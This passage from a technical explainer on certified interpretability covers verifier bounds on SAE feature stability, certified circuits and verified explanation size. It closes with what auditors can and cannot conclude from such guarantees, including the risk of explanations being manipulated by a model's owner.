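The other 17 or 18 may also be stable, because a verifier overestimates the range of values a network can produce and so may fail to prove something true. Suppose a feature's activation is ReLU(a − b), where a = x + 1, b = x, and x lies between 0 and 2. The difference is always 1, so the feature is always active. But a verifier that bounds a and b separately gets a range of 1 to 3 for a and 0 to 2 for b. From those ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3, so the verifier can't rule out that the feature switches off.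 The true number of stable features lies between the number proved and the number that survive the strongest attack found.

The result also depends on the region, which Ladner and Althoff built around the layer's activations for a sample of reworded sentences. The region may contain points that no real sentence produces, which makes the result too pessimistic. It may also leave out the activations of paraphrases outside the sample, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover them.

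Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE to stay close to the model throughout the region, not only on ordinary text. This cut the proven limit on the SAE's reconstruction error by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from about 73 to 14. The number of features provably retained rose only slightly and was still two or three.

They attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. This is plausible, but the 21% figure doesn't show how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the SAE or the verifier. They also point out that stability alone isn't enough. An SAE that displayed the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor.

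### Certified circuits

Researchers find a circuit using a set of examples, so a slightly different set may give a different circuit even when nobody alters the model's input. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing circuit-finding method 1,000 times, randomly deleting some of the examples each time. In their standard setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of deletion. They keep a component if it appears in more than 95% of the runs.

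The number of edits that the certificate covers is:

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of runs and p is the chance of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the certificate covers one added, removed or replaced example. Raising p to 0.99 gives r = 59, but the method then needs a large set of examples so that enough remain in each run.

The formula holds because deletion removes the edited example in 60% of runs, and in those runs the edit makes no difference. The edit can therefore change a component's share of runs by at most 40 percentage points, so a component that appeared in 95% of runs must still appear in at least 55%.

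The certificate guarantees that the component would still appear in most runs. The paper's theorem makes the stronger claim that the component stays in the certified circuit, which doesn't follow. Suppose each photograph is deleted with probability 0.6, and the method includes a neuron whenever at least one of six photographs showing a crocodile's teeth survives. The neuron then appears in 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, of the runs. Removing one of those photographs from the set lowers this to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%, and the neuron drops out of the certified circuit.

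The method produced much smaller circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name needed 12.9% of the connections instead of 30% for the same accuracy. In the image network ResNet-101, circuits for ImageNet classes used 34% of the neurons instead of 70%, and their accuracy rose from 83% to 95%.

The accuracy figures for images need careful interpretation because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong may capture the concept of a crocodile well, but it doesn't explain the network's mistakes, which an auditor most needs to understand.

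The certificate also does not cover altered inputs. Anani and colleagues describe separate work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that covers small changes to the input of a fixed circuit, but only for small models, because it relies on exact verifiers. Anani and colleagues also warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour.

In 2024, Li, Pang and colleagues pointed out that existing provable defences for graph neural networks protected only the classifications, and suggested developing explainers with similar guarantees. A guarantee for an explanation has to cover many outputs, because an explainer returns a score for every edge rather than a single label.

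### Explanations whose size is a warning

Unlike certified circuits, the distance-restricted explanations described earlier come with a guarantee for altered inputs. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) made these explanations smaller and faster to compute, and found that their size can help detect incorrect predictions and out-of-distribution inputs.

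One study compared two networks for handwritten digits, one ordinary and one adversarially trained with each pixel allowed to change by 5% of its range. The table covers unaltered images.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions proved robust | 4% | 52.3% |
| Pixels in the explanation of a correct prediction | 177 | 128 |
| Wrong predictions proved robust | 0.3% | 2% |
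| Pixels in the explanation of a wrong prediction | 399 | 311 |

Adversarial training made the explanations of correct predictions 28% smaller. This figure understates the effect because the averages leave out images for which no attack within the budget exists. The explanations for these images are empty. Counting them as zero pixels lowers the average from about 170 to 61.

Explanations of wrong predictions were more than twice as large as those of right ones in both networks. Wu, Li and colleagues used this difference to flag likely mistakes. A simple classifier based on the size of the explanation and the network's confidence told right predictions from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Explanation size was also better than confidence for detecting images that were not digits.

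Half of the predictions in the test of wrong answers were mistakes, far more than an auditor would normally see, since the ordinary digit network is wrong about 6% of the time. If the classifier is right 82% of the time on both correct and incorrect predictions, then in 1,000 images it would flag about 51 mistakes and about 169 correct predictions. These warnings could still help choose which cases a person should review.

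### What an auditor can conclude

The checks need different kinds of access.

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Repeat the explanation for slightly altered inputs | Predictions and explanations |
| Average the explanation over noisy copies | Explanations |
| Compute it on a smoothed copy of the network | Weights |
| Prove which SAE features remain active | Weights of the model and the SAE |
| Certify a circuit | Weights and the examples that define the behaviour |
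| Compute a formal explanation | Weights of a model small enough for a verifier |

If an auditor slightly varies a rejected loan application and the explanation keeps naming salary, the auditor can conclude that the explanation doesn't depend on the exact figures in the form. It may still be unfaithful to the model, because a bank that sent every applicant the same explanation would also pass this test. The auditor can check faithfulness by changing the salary and measuring how the model's score changes.

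Instability is a reason not to rely on any single version of an explanation, for example as the stated ground for a rejection. It doesn't prove tampering, because plain noise or a real change in the evidence the model uses can have the same effect. Comparing the model's scores can help distinguish these cases. If the score has hardly moved, a sharp bend in the model's surface is a likely cause. If it has moved a good deal without crossing the threshold, the evidence the model uses may have changed too.

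An auditor given a certified explanation should first check which changes the certificate covers. A certificate for a circuit covers changes to the examples, while a formal explanation covers changes to the input up to a stated size. Neither shows that the prediction is right. In the digit experiment, the verifier proved that 2% of the adversarially trained network's wrong predictions were robust, so no small change to those images would have corrected the predictions.

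A model's owner can also make its explanations misleading. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that training can change a model's explanations almost at will without changing its behaviour on real data. Auditors therefore need some tests that don't rely on explanations. For example, if adding two pets to an application turns a rejection into an approval, the bank's model uses pets, even if no explanation mentions them.
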